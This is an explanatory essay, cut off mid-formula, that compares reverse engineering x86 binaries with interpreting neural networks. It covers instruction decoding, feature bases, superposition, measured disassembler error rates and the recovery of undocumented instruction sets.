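# Disassembling machine code and learning a feature basis for neural networks

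## What does a disassembler start with that a neural network does not supply?

Reverse engineering means examining something that was made to find out how it works. Security analysts do this to software when nobody will give them the source code or when the program is malware. They start from a binary, the file of bytes that a processor runs, and reconstruct what the program does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, attempt the same with trained neural networks. They have every number in the network and want to know what procedure those numbers implement.

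Interpretability researchers often explain their work by comparing it to disassembling machine code. The comparison hides a difference that appears early in either job. The binary analyst has a manual for the machine that runs the program, but it takes some care to work out whether the interpretability researcher lacks such a manual or lacks something else. The quickest way to start is to use the manual once.

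### Three bytes of machine code

A processor executes instructions, small operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Its instruction set is the full list of these operations, with the bit pattern and effect of each, and the manufacturer normally publishes it. Suppose an analyst finds the bytes 48 01 d8 in a program for a 64-bit PC. In this hexadecimal notation, each digit stands for four bits, so d8 is 1101 1000. The instruction manual for AMD's 64-bit processors (AMD, 2012) defines the fields in these bytes.

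| Byte | Bits | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0100 | marker | this byte is a "REX" prefix, which modifies the instruction after it |
| | 1 | W | the operands are 64 bits wide |
| | 000 | R, X, B | no use of the eight extra registers |
| 01 | 0000 0001 | opcode | add a register to a second operand |
| d8 | 11 | mod | the second operand is also a register |
| | 011 | reg | the register to add is rbx |
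| | 000 | r/m | the second operand is rax |

A register is one of the processor's few built-in storage slots. Opcode 01 stores the sum in the r/m operand, so the three bytes decode to `add rax, rbx`, which adds the contents of rbx to rax and keeps the result in rax.

To read these bytes correctly, the analyst has to know the processor's mode and that an instruction begins at the 48. Without the 48, the other two bytes add only the lower 32 bits of the same registers. In 32-bit mode, the 48 is a complete instruction that subtracts 1 from a register, because AMD took the codes 40 to 4f for its new prefix from the old one-byte increment and decrement instructions. Reading the bytes at a known starting address as one instruction is called decoding. Disassembly, the recovery of all the instructions of a program, also includes finding those starting addresses, which is most of the difficulty. Once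 the mode and address are known, decoding is a table lookup, and competent analysts will get the same result.

The analyst has to work out from the rest of the code what the value in rax represents in a given program, because AMD's manual doesn't cover that. The same three-byte instruction could add shipping to an invoice or move a pointer along a list.

### The arithmetic of a network

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from one particular input to an output, and they change with the input. The computation runs in layers, each of which takes a vector x of activations and produces another. In the plainest kind of layer,

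h = σ(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets (the biases), and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of h is a neuron. A neuron with weights 3 and −4 and no bias, given the inputs 2 and 1, computes 6 − 4 = 2 and passes on 2. Given 2 and 2, it computes −2 and passes on 0.

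Large language models use an arrangement called the transformer, whose arithmetic Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out in a few lines. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Every layer then adds two things to that vector: the output a of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output m of an MLP block, which contains the neurons. The running total after layer i is the residual stream,

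rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ.

Attention takes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the text. The softmax function, exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), turns raw scores into the weights. A normalisation step divides the vector by its own size before each block. These steps, together with matrix products and an activation function, are nearly all of the network's operations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in much of this research, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which all follow the same formulas.

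In this sense a network does have an instruction set, much shorter than a PC's. Anyone with the weights can say exactly what each one does. For example, the entry in row 40, column 7 of W multiplies activation 7 and adds the product to neuron 40. But this helps about as much as "add rbx to rax" helps someone who doesn't know what either register holds. Anything a network fails to supply is one level of abstraction above the arithmetic.

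### Olah's analogy

In June 2022, Chris Olah compared reverse engineering a computer program with reverse engineering a neural network in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah works at the AI company Anthropic and did much of the early work on this approach to understanding networks. His table matches parts of a program to parts of a network as follows.

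| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A researcher with a copy of the network already has the first three rows of Olah's table. The parameters are on disk, the architecture is part of the code that runs them, and anybody can record the activations. The architecture is a full counterpart to the processor row, which includes the instruction set. The researcher still has to discover the fourth row. Programmers think of memory as a set of discrete variables, but the machine holds only a long run of bytes, so a reverse engineer has to work out which stretches of bytes form one variable before asking what the variable means. Olah thinks anyone reverse engineering a network faces the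 same task, and calls it "arguably" the central one. The division of memory into variables is therefore the item missing from his table.

A binary analyst starts without a list of variables, just as someone studying a neural network does, so the popular version of the analogy, in which only the binary has a manual, is wrong. On Olah's account, the analyst does start with a convenient memory layout. Most bytes hold part of a single variable, partly because programmers find that easier to think about and partly because hardware handles whole bytes efficiently. This often, but not always, makes it obvious how memory maps onto variables.

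Why divide the activations at all? Olah's argument starts from the size of the input space, whose volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nobody can understand a function over such a space by trying inputs. A reverse engineer copes with an ordinary program because the code is a finite description of its behaviour, and a network's parameters are a finite description too. But a parameter only records how one activation affects another, so it means nothing until someone knows what the two activations stand for. (In a few special architectures, such as transformers with attention and no MLP blocks, a researcher can describe everything in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the problem.)

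*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), a talk, gives an example from an image-recognition network. The weights between two unlabelled neurons are a small grid of numbers with no obvious meaning. Once the researcher knows that one neuron detects a dog's head facing right and the other detects a head together with a neck, they can see that the first neuron excites the second when the head is on the side where it should be. Olah compares the weights to assembly instructions and the labels to variable names. He also mentions a difference that labelling does not remove. Programmers write source code and then compile it, but training produces parameters directly from an objective, so there was never any source code to recover.

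### Features and the freedom to rotate

Features are the candidate for a neural network's equivalent of program variables. Olah's easy definition of a feature is a nameable property of the input, such as "contains a car", which the network represents as a direction in activation space. He dislikes this definition because it excludes features that people cannot understand. He prefers a vaguer one, in which features are the independent units that make up a representation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) somewhat reluctantly adopts a third definition, that a feature is anything a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. Defining a feature as any function of the input is simple but too broad, since "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review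 by some thirty researchers, reports that there is still no satisfying formal definition.

Most work assumes the "direction" part, so the activation vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Only this step is assumed to be a plain sum, and the features themselves may depend on the input in complicated ways.

It would be very convenient if each direction lay along one coordinate, so that entry 7 of the vector was one feature and entry 8 another. Between two linear layers there is no reason to expect it. Let the first layer multiply by W₁ and the second by W₂, with no activation function in between, and let R be any rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ. Then

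(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂(RᵀR)W₁ = W₂W₁.

Every number in the middle has changed, but the output is the same for every input. Suppose the original middle vector was (1, 0) for a plural noun and (0, 1) for the past tense. After a 45° rotation, the plural becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the past tense becomes (−0.71, 0.71), so the second coordinate responds equally to both. A researcher who treated each coordinate as a variable would find two separate variables in the original network and two mixed ones in the rotated network, though both networks compute the same function. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with any invertible matrix M and its inverse, so the possible changes are not limited to rotations.

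This applies to working language models. *SliceGPT* (2024) contains a theorem that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream by any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), provided the next block undoes it, with no change in the result. The normalisation step causes no difficulty because it divides by the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Nor does the activation function inside an MLP block, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The block computes W_out σ(W_in x). With W_in Qᵀ and Q W_out in place of the old weights, the input Qx produces

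Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x),

and the rotation has cancelled before σ acts. In attention, *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows, a rotation applied to both vectors in each comparison cancels from their product, so softmax receives the same scores. One older kind of normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector and so treats one direction specially, but *SliceGPT* includes a way to rewrite such models first. Engineers exploit all this for unglamorous ends: *SliceGPT* uses rotation to delete rows and columns of the weight matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run models with 4-bit numbers.

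The freedom to rotate ends where an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), a vector of length 1. Rotate (1, −1) by 45° first and it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, with length 1.41. No later rotation can turn one result into the other, because rotations preserve length. The coordinates inside an MLP block are therefore special, unlike those of the residual stream. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out its coordinate directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Olah compares this to a processor whose operations work on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep information in bytes. Strictly speaking, the term "neuron" applies only to coordinates in a privileged basis.

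To measure how much this matters, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that would account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundredth as many components when they used the activations inside the MLP blocks, right after the activation function, as when they used the blocks' outputs, which have already passed through another matrix. The outputs contain the same information, but it is spread over coordinates that have no particular meaning.

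In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream have slightly more special status than the algebra suggests. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, an Anthropic study, ruled out normalisation and rounding as the cause and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports that explanation with a direct test. Rotating the coordinates made no difference to plain gradient descent beyond an error of 10⁻¹⁵, but it changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size. This effect is much weaker than a one-to-one match between features and coordinates.

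### More features than neurons

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the evidence back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

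One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To produce it deliberately, Elhage and colleagues generated inputs in which each entry was a feature, compressed each input x with a matrix W into a smaller vector h = Wx, and trained the network to recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when most features were present (nonzero) at once. When features were rare, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

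An idealised pentagon shows how this can work and how it can fail. Its five directions are 72° apart, each has length 1.20, and every bias is −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the two far features get negative numbers, which ReLU sets to 0, so the input is recovered perfectly. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each gets 1.45 − 1.17 − 0.45 = −0.17, which ReLU sets to 0, so both disappear. The only positive output is 0.45 for feature 2, which lies between them and was absent. When each feature is present on 5% of inputs, as in one of the pentagon experiments, two or more coincide only about 2% of the time, and these occasional large errors add up to less than the error from discarding three features for good.

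Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, though people often confuse them. The 45° example above has two features, two coordinates and no superposition, yet each coordinate mixes both features. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, where the word "neuron" does not apply. When there is superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because five directions in a plane cannot all lie on two axes. Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far their toy networks resemble real ones, and the evidence for superposition in large models is less direct.

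Neurons also fail only to a degree, and research from 2026 suggests that they fail less badly than earlier work indicated. On the verb task, Arora and colleagues accounted for almost all of the model's behaviour with about 200 MLP neurons, no more than the number of learned features they needed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the word after "an" begin with a vowel. When they switched off the other 86,010 neurons in the same six layers, except four that matter for a great many prompts, the model's prediction barely changed. But across a broad sample of text, small groups of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Architecture also matters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026)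 reports that neurons are much less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised sub-networks, than in ordinary models.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain why these results can all be true. Neurons seem to work for broad, common tasks but not for narrow ones. They were about as interpretable as learned features on the inputs that activated them most, but noticeably less interpretable over their whole range of activity. In a test of 1,500 specific two-word phrases, a learned dictionary had an entry whose strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons.

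### The missing-basis thesis

If the coordinates don't work as variables, researchers must find other units. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations. This dictionary is called a feature basis, although it isn't a basis in the mathematical sense because it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

The missing-basis thesis, which much of the field takes for granted but seldom states, is that networks are harder to reverse engineer than binaries mainly because they don't come with a vocabulary of basic units. Nobody doubts that the lack of units makes the work harder, but the thesis is that it accounts for more of the difference in difficulty than everything else does, including the hundreds of billions of parameters in the largest models and the absence of any source code behind them. The thesis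 has two implications that can be checked. Taking away a processor's manual would make binaries hard in something like the way networks are hard, and supplying a network's units would remove most of the difficulty.

"Vocabulary" can mean three different things, and any of them can be missing without the others. One is the list of units to be found. For machine code, the processor's manufacturer publishes this list. For neural networks, Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that the right way to break a model into atomic units "remains a central problem".

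A disassembler also starts with well-defined boundaries between units. An x86 instruction has a definite last byte once the analyst knows its first, though finding the first can be hard. A feature's boundaries are unclear in at least two ways. The analyst has to decide how strongly a direction must be active before the feature counts as present, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's result shows that this threshold can change what a neuron appears to mean. The analyst also has to decide whether two nearly parallel directions are one feature or two, and there is no published standard for deciding.

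A disassembler also starts with the rules by which units interact. The effect of `add rax, rbx`, for example, depends only on those two registers. In a network, knowing the units gives part of these rules. If feature i has direction d in one layer, the next layer multiplies by W, and a later feature j takes its input along a direction e, then e·Wd is the strength of the connection from i to j. But the activation function that follows makes the effect of feature i depend on which other features are present. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together yield a weak feature 2, which nobody would guess from a list of five labels. Sharkey and colleagues object to dictionary methods on related grounds, because these methods find directions in the activations, while the mechanisms that act on them are in the weights.

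## Why does disassembly still make errors when the instruction set is documented?

Disassembly still makes errors because an instruction can be looked up in the manual only once its starting point is known, and nothing in a program's bytes marks where instructions start. On x86, the instruction-set family of ordinary PCs (x64 is its 64-bit version), an instruction can start at any address and be 1 to 15 bytes long. Programs also keep data, such as tables of constants, among their instructions, and compilers add padding that the processor never executes. The two classic methods of finding the starting addresses, linear sweep and recursive descent, can each fail even on a very short program.

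### Two readings of seven bytes

The program is eb 01 e8 48 01 d8 c3. Counting from 0, bytes 3 to 5 are the addition decoded earlier, 48 01 d8. The last byte, c3, returns from the current function.

Linear sweep begins at the first byte and assumes that each instruction starts where the last one ended. The byte eb is a short jump with its distance in the next byte, so the first instruction is eb 01. The next byte, e8, is a call to another function, and it takes its distance from the four bytes that follow, 48 01 d8 c3, which are the last in the program. Linear sweep therefore reports a jump and a call, and misses the addition and the return. A careful reader might suspect an error, because those four bytes, read as a distance, would send the call about a billion bytes backwards.

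Recursive descent follows the path the processor would take. It also decodes eb 01 first, but then calculates the jump's destination. The distance counts from the end of the jump instruction, so the destination is 2 + 1 = 3. It decodes 48 01 d8, the addition, at byte 3 and the return at byte 6, which ends the path. It skips byte 2, which the processor never executes, so its disassembly is correct in this case.

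Recursive descent is just as easy to defeat. If the first two bytes are ff e0 instead, the program jumps to the address in the register rax. If rax holds the address of byte 3, the program takes the same path as before. But that address is in rax only while the program is running, so recursive descent cannot follow the jump and stops after one instruction. Programmers call this an indirect jump. Compilers often produce one when a program has to choose between many cases, and calls through function pointers are also indirect.

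Here is what the original seven bytes mean from every possible starting point.

| Start | Bytes | Instruction | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eb 01 | jump to byte 3 | yes |
| 1 | 01 e8 | add ebp to eax | no |
| 2 | e8 48 01 d8 c3 | call a distant address | no |
| 3 | 48 01 d8 | add rbx to rax | yes |
| 4 | 01 d8 | add ebx to eax | no |
| 5 | d8 c3 | add two floating-point registers | no |
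| 6 | c3 | return | yes |

All seven rows are correct according to the manual, so the manual cannot help anyone choose between them.

Real programs show the same pattern as the table. In *Disassembly as Weighted Interval Scheduling with Learned Weights*, Flores-Montoya, Lim and colleagues (2025) decoded the C standard library for 64-bit PCs from every address in its 1.1 MB of code. They got 1,128,485 valid instructions, roughly one per byte, with an average length of 3.2 bytes. If the real instructions are about that long and don't overlap, around two thirds of the candidates are false. The x86 instruction set is so dense that decoding from a wrong address seldom produces an invalid instruction.

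Real instructions do occasionally overlap. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the same researchers found a conditional jump that skips a one-byte prefix, `lock`, which stops other processors from interfering with the instruction after it. The program runs that instruction without the prefix if it takes the jump and with the prefix if it doesn't, so both ways of decoding the bytes are correct.

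### What the halting problem rules out

No algorithm can separate code from data correctly in every program. If the bytes 48 01 d8 directly follow the last instruction of any program P, they are code if P finishes, because the processor then executes them, and data if P loops forever, because the processor never reaches them. A disassembler that always classified them correctly would therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024) quote a version of this argument from the decompilation researcher Cifuentes in *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries*, and report that most of the field considers disassembly undecidable for this reason.

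They also point out that one can decode every address, as in the table above. This procedure always finishes, and its output contains every real instruction, as long as the program doesn't rewrite itself as it runs. The two claims are compatible because they use different definitions of disassembly. It is easy to produce a list that includes the real instructions, but the list also includes many false ones, which are difficult to remove.

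How much more an analyst needs depends on the job, and Engel and colleagues proved five theorems about this with a computer proof assistant. The list of all decodings is enough for stepping through a program in a debugger. It is also enough for changing single instructions in place, provided the program never jumps into the middle of an instruction or reads its own instructions as data. Verifying that a program is safe requires a list of addresses that includes every one the processor could reach. Tracing all the paths through a program, or moving its code around, requires the destinations of the indirect jumps. No algorithm can find the reachable addresses or the jump destinations precisely for every program, so the theorems treat this information as given.

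Because of the halting problem, no disassembler can be guaranteed correct on every binary, so every practical tool relies somewhere on rules that usually hold. A disassembler could still make no mistakes on any program a compiler has ever produced, since compilers follow regular patterns. *Analyzing Bytes* also describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which working out where an indirect jump goes requires analysing the code, and analysing the code requires disassembling it.

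### Error rates on compiled programs

*SoK*, by Pang, Yu and colleagues, has the most detailed measurements. They read the source code of nine open-source disassembly tools, then ran these and two commercial tools on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries. They built the binaries themselves, mostly with modified compilers that recorded where every instruction went, so they knew the right answers. The relevant scores are precision, the share of reported instructions that are real, and recall, the share of real instructions that the tool reports.

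The standard linear-sweep tool is objdump. Its average precision was between 99.90% and 99.98% on Linux, depending on the compiler's optimisation level, and between 97.6% and 99.0% on Windows. Precision fell to about 84% on the worst binaries. These included OpenSSL, a cryptography library whose hand-written assembly code contains a lot of data that objdump decoded as instructions. Average recall stayed at 99.9% or higher throughout.

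Recursive descent, by contrast, was almost never wrong when used alone, but it missed 49.35% of the code on average because it could not follow indirect jumps and calls. To find more of it, tool builders add heuristics, which are rules that usually work but carry no guarantee. The most important one searches the gaps for byte patterns that typically open a function and starts a new descent at each match. This increased the amount of code found by 31.55%. The tool angr also runs a linear sweep over the remaining gaps, which added another 8.20%.

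These gains come with false positives. The pattern search was right about function starts only 77.53% of the time on average. When angr also treated the beginning of each swept region as a function start, it found 23% more functions, but its precision on functions dropped by 27 percentage points.

Pang and colleagues also sorted the false instructions by cause. The table gives percentages of each tool's false instructions.

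| Tool | Padding read as code | Data read as code | Wrong function start | Call that never returns | Wrong jump table | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| angr | 10.5 | 10.3 | 76.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dyninst | 0 | 0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Ghidra | 0 | 0 | 18.2 | 65.4 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| Radare2 | 0 | 0 | 96.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0 |

The fourth cause arises because recursive descent normally continues with the instruction after a call, assuming the called function will return. A function that ends the program never returns, so the compiler can put anything after a call to it. A jump table is a list of destinations for an indirect jump, and a tool that overestimates its length will follow entries that aren't destinations. Every column except "Other", which includes ordinary bugs in the tools, covers errors where a tool decoded bytes at an address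 where no instruction starts.

An earlier study was much more optimistic. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries*, Andriesse, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested nine disassemblers on 981 binaries and concluded that researchers held an "overly pessimistic" view of how common data in code and overlapping instructions are. According to their conference slides, linear sweep was 100% correct on Linux files, which had no data among the code, and 99% correct on Windows files. IDA Pro, a leading commercial tool, found 96% to 99% of the instructions.

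Pang and colleagues think that this study unintentionally overstated the accuracy of linear sweep because it left out many programs that do have data in their code. Their own collection had 295 instances. The two studies' averages, 99.9% and 100%, are close, and the dispute is about the worst cases. An analyst who opens an unfamiliar binary can't know in advance whether it is a bad case like OpenSSL. *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* (2020) takes a position between the two, calling linear sweep "incidentally highly accurate" but no long-term solution.

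In all three studies, finding functions was harder than finding instructions. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the recursive tools missed a quarter of the functions on average. Functions are one level above instructions, and the processor's manual doesn't define where a function starts.

### Checking a disassembly by running the program

These studies needed the source code of their test programs to know the correct disassembly, but an analyst usually has only the binary. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to evaluate disassembly without source code. It treats a disassembly as a set of pairs, each made of an address and the instruction there. A disassembly is sound if every pair in it is correct, and complete if it contains every correct pair.

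The real pairs in the seven bytes are the jump at 0, the addition at 3 and the return at 6. Linear sweep gives the jump at 0 and a call at 2, so it is neither sound nor complete. The table of all seven decodings is complete but not sound. Recursive descent is sound and complete on the original bytes, but only sound on the version with the indirect jump.

Wijayadi and colleagues' tool, TraceBin, runs the program and records each instruction that the processor executes. Anything executed is certainly code, so the disassembly is wrong if it has no instruction at that address, or a different one. TraceBin stores each instruction only once, because a record of every repetition would be enormous. One run of the GCC compiler from a standard benchmark suite executes about 91 billion instructions, but the binary contains only about 690,000.

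They tested five disassemblers on 40 benchmark programs, each compiled in twelve ways. In the main comparison, objdump made no errors, while the four recursive tools all made some. Depending on the compiler settings, angr got between 9 and 3,482 instructions wrong over the whole set of programs, and Radare2 between about 57,000 and 774,000. No recursive tool was best on every program, and changing only the compiler settings could reverse their order. On one version of the Perl interpreter, Radare2 made 13,869 errors and Ghidra made none, but on a more heavily optimised version, Radare2 made 9 and Ghidra made 7,016.

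The error-free result for objdump is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the test checked the disassembly against a record of executed instructions. Such a record can reveal real instructions that the disassembler missed or misread, but not instructions it invented in bytes that never run. Linear sweep makes this second kind of error when it decodes padding and data as instructions. The benchmark workloads also ran only 47.5% of the source code on average, so any errors in the rest went undetected.

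In exchange, TraceBin provides certainty about the errors it does find, on any binary the analyst can run. Those errors can matter a good deal. Wijayadi and colleagues built demonstration programs in which a disassembly error hid a deliberately inserted vulnerability from the analyst.

### Learned disassemblers and landing markers

Since the heuristics are guesses about what compilers usually do, it makes sense to fit them to compiled programs. Flores-Montoya and colleagues did this without a neural network. Their tool generates candidate blocks of code and data, scores each one with weighted heuristics, then selects the set of non-overlapping blocks with the highest total score. This selection is like scheduling jobs with fixed start and end times on a single machine, and a fast algorithm solves it exactly. The researchers learned the weights from programs with known answers, and 40% of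 the heuristics got a weight of zero. In every dataset they tried, the tool disassembled more binaries perfectly than any competing tool.

*DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) decodes the bytes at every address and uses a transformer to classify each candidate instruction as real or false by comparing it with the candidates around it. On real-world programs outside the training data, this network and the earlier ones in the comparison all scored above 99% on F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. XDA, an older network, did best. It works on raw bytes without decoding them, so it seems that a network can learn where instructions start from the statistics of the bytes alone. However, XDA learned from labelled examples, and the labels for programs built with the two main Linux compilers came from a linear sweep with a conventional decoder, which people had written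 using the manual.

The learned methods help most on programs designed to defeat disassembly. An obfuscator called desync-cc inserts junk bytes, like the e8 in the seven-byte program, behind a condition that always turns out the same way. A recursive disassembler can't detect that one branch never runs, so it decodes the junk. On these programs, Wang and colleagues' network scored between 0.93 and 0.99 at finding function starts, compared with 0.52 to 0.81 for Ghidra and 0.07 to 0.33 for IDA Pro. Learned methods can't help when the file doesn't contain the code in readable form. Themida, a commercial obfuscator, encrypts or compresses the program until it runs, and over 98% of the instructions that the test programs executed were in sections that a disassembler can't read from the file.

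Training data is a problem for unusual processors and file formats. In *Neurosymbolic Disassembly*, Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoid it by training a small network afresh on each binary. They start from Ghidra's cautious division into code and data. The network learns to satisfy eight logical rules as far as possible, for instance that the target of a jump should be code. Newly found code goes back to Ghidra, which follows it to more code, for up to five rounds. On OpenSSL, this raised the F1 score from 0.936 for Ghidra alone to 0.973. Recall rose from 89% to almost 100%, while precision fell from 99% to 95%. DDisasm, the rule-based tool that Flores-Montoya and colleagues built on, scored 0.426. The rules without the network scored the same as Ghidra alone.

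Another approach gets the missing information from the compiler. Recent Intel processors support a marker instruction, `endbr64`, which the compiler puts wherever an indirect jump may legitimately land. The processor stops the program if an indirect jump lands anywhere else. The markers are meant to stop attackers from jumping into the middle of existing code, but they also provide a partial list of starting addresses. In *Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) modified a tool that used to decode every address. The modified tool follows direct jumps and otherwise starts only at markers, which made adding monitoring code to a binary up to 1.3 times faster.

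The markers help only with programs whose compiler emitted them. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* proposes storing more of the compiler's information in the file. This would remove the source of the difficulty, which is that the compiler determines where every instruction starts and then discards that information.

### Errors in the decoding itself

Besides mistaking where instructions are, disassemblers can misread an instruction at the right address. *Differential analysis of x86-64 instruction decoders* (Woodruff, Carroll and Peters, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of decoding error. A decoder may accept bytes that the processor would reject, reject bytes that the processor would accept, or accept a valid instruction and misinterpret it.

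Some processors have few enough possible instructions to test them all. There are about 4.3 billion four-byte strings, which take little more than an hour to test at a million a second, and engineers have tested an ARM decoder exhaustively. A 15-byte x86 instruction has about 10³⁶ possibilities, so Woodruff and colleagues' tool, Mishegos, tests a sample. It builds an overlong instruction of up to 26 bytes, with plausible prefixes and operation codes and random operands, then slides a 15-byte window along it and gives each window to several decoders. When most of the decoders agree, one that disagrees is probably wrong.

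Seven decoders ran for four hours on 39.7 million distinct inputs. At least one decoder differed from the others on whether the instruction was valid in 15.4 million cases, and on its length in 3.4 million. A wrong length is especially awkward because it also misplaces the start of the next instruction. For a call with an unusual prefix, most decoders gave a length of 6 bytes, but Capstone, a popular decoder, gave 4, so a linear sweep that used Capstone would start the next instruction two bytes too early.

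These numbers look dreadful for a task that amounts to looking things up in a table. But Mishegos generates inputs in order to cause trouble, and many of them carry piles of prefixes that no compiler would emit. The errors were also very unevenly distributed. The GNU decoder, libopcodes, accounted for 57% of the disagreements about validity, and most of the rest came from Capstone and a third decoder, DynamoRIO. For Intel's own decoder, XED, the researchers checked every suspicious case and were left with three mishandled instructions, two of them specific to processors from VIA, a small manufacturer. (Processors also execute some instructions that their manuals leave out, and a decoder written from the manual can't be expected to know those.)

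Decoding is very nearly a solved problem for the code that compilers produce. The GNU decoder, which had the most disagreements on strange inputs, is the one inside objdump. Woodruff and colleagues tested the decoder from version 2.30. Pang and colleagues used the same version of objdump, which averaged at least 99.9% precision and recall on compiled Linux programs. They attributed all of its false instructions to padding and data rather than faulty decoding. A wrong operand might not have shown up in their scores, but a wrong instruction length would have.

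The instruction set manual defines what the bytes at a given address mean, but not which addresses begin real instructions. It does make that second question far more manageable, because each address and mode has at most one candidate instruction, so a disassembler only has to choose from a finite list. Most of those choices rely on the regular patterns in compiled code. Objdump's precision ranged from almost 100% on programs with regular code to about 84% on the worst ones, even though it used the same manual for every binary. The missing-basis thesis attributes the tractability of binaries to the manual, but it is also partly due to compilers.

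## How can an undocumented instruction set be recovered?

An analyst who has a processor but no manual can recover most of its instruction set by running instructions on it and recording what changes, but can recover far less from only a program written for that processor. Some embedded chips have no public manual, and NVIDIA documents only part of the instruction set of its graphics processors (GPUs). To make a program hard to analyze, software authors sometimes invent an instruction set, translate the program into it, and ship the result with an interpreter, called a virtual machine, that executes it.

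Undocumented instruction sets are computing's closest test of the missing-basis thesis, because the vocabulary certainly exists but the analyst doesn't have it.

### From the bytes alone

An analyst who has only a binary file first needs to know how the processor orders bytes and how long its instructions are. A big-endian processor stores the 16-bit number 1 as 00 01, and a little-endian one stores it as 01 00. Small numbers are common in programs, so the more frequent pair usually shows the byte order. Andreassen and Morrison (2024), in *Discovery of Endianness and Instruction Size Characteristics in Binary Programs*, counted these two pairs and the matching pairs for −2 (ff fe and fe ff), then trained standard classifiers on the counts. They tested each classifier on an architecture left out of its training, to simulate an unknown processor. The best one got the byte order right 99.4%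 of the time, compared with 55.6% for always guessing the more common order.

Fixed-length instructions create a repeating pattern in the file. If every instruction has four bytes, the bytes that hold operation codes recur every four positions, so a copy of the file shifted by 4 or 8 bytes correlates with the original better than a copy shifted by 5. Using these correlations on one program from each of 77 architectures, Andreassen and Morrison distinguished fixed-length from variable-length instruction sets 86.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for always guessing the more common kind. For fixed-length sets, they identified the length correctly 88.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the most common length. Two of the lengths, 24 and 128 bits, each occurred in only one architecture, so leaving that architecture out of training left no examples of the correct length.

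The analyst can then look for the instructions that call functions and return from them, since these divide a program into parts. *Reverse engineering of binary programs for custom virtual machines* (Chernov and Troshina, 2012) proposed finding them from how compilers usually arrange code. The last instruction in the code is probably a return. Compilers place functions one after another, so the target of a call usually comes just after a return. Similar rules identify jumps, and a repeated pattern of loads and stores suggests that the program is copying memory.

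Pettersen and Morrison (2024), in *Call Graph Discovery in Binary Programs from Unknown Instruction Set Architectures*, turned the rule about calls and returns into a score. For each pair of a possible call code and a possible return code, they computed

score = (2v + p) / 3n,

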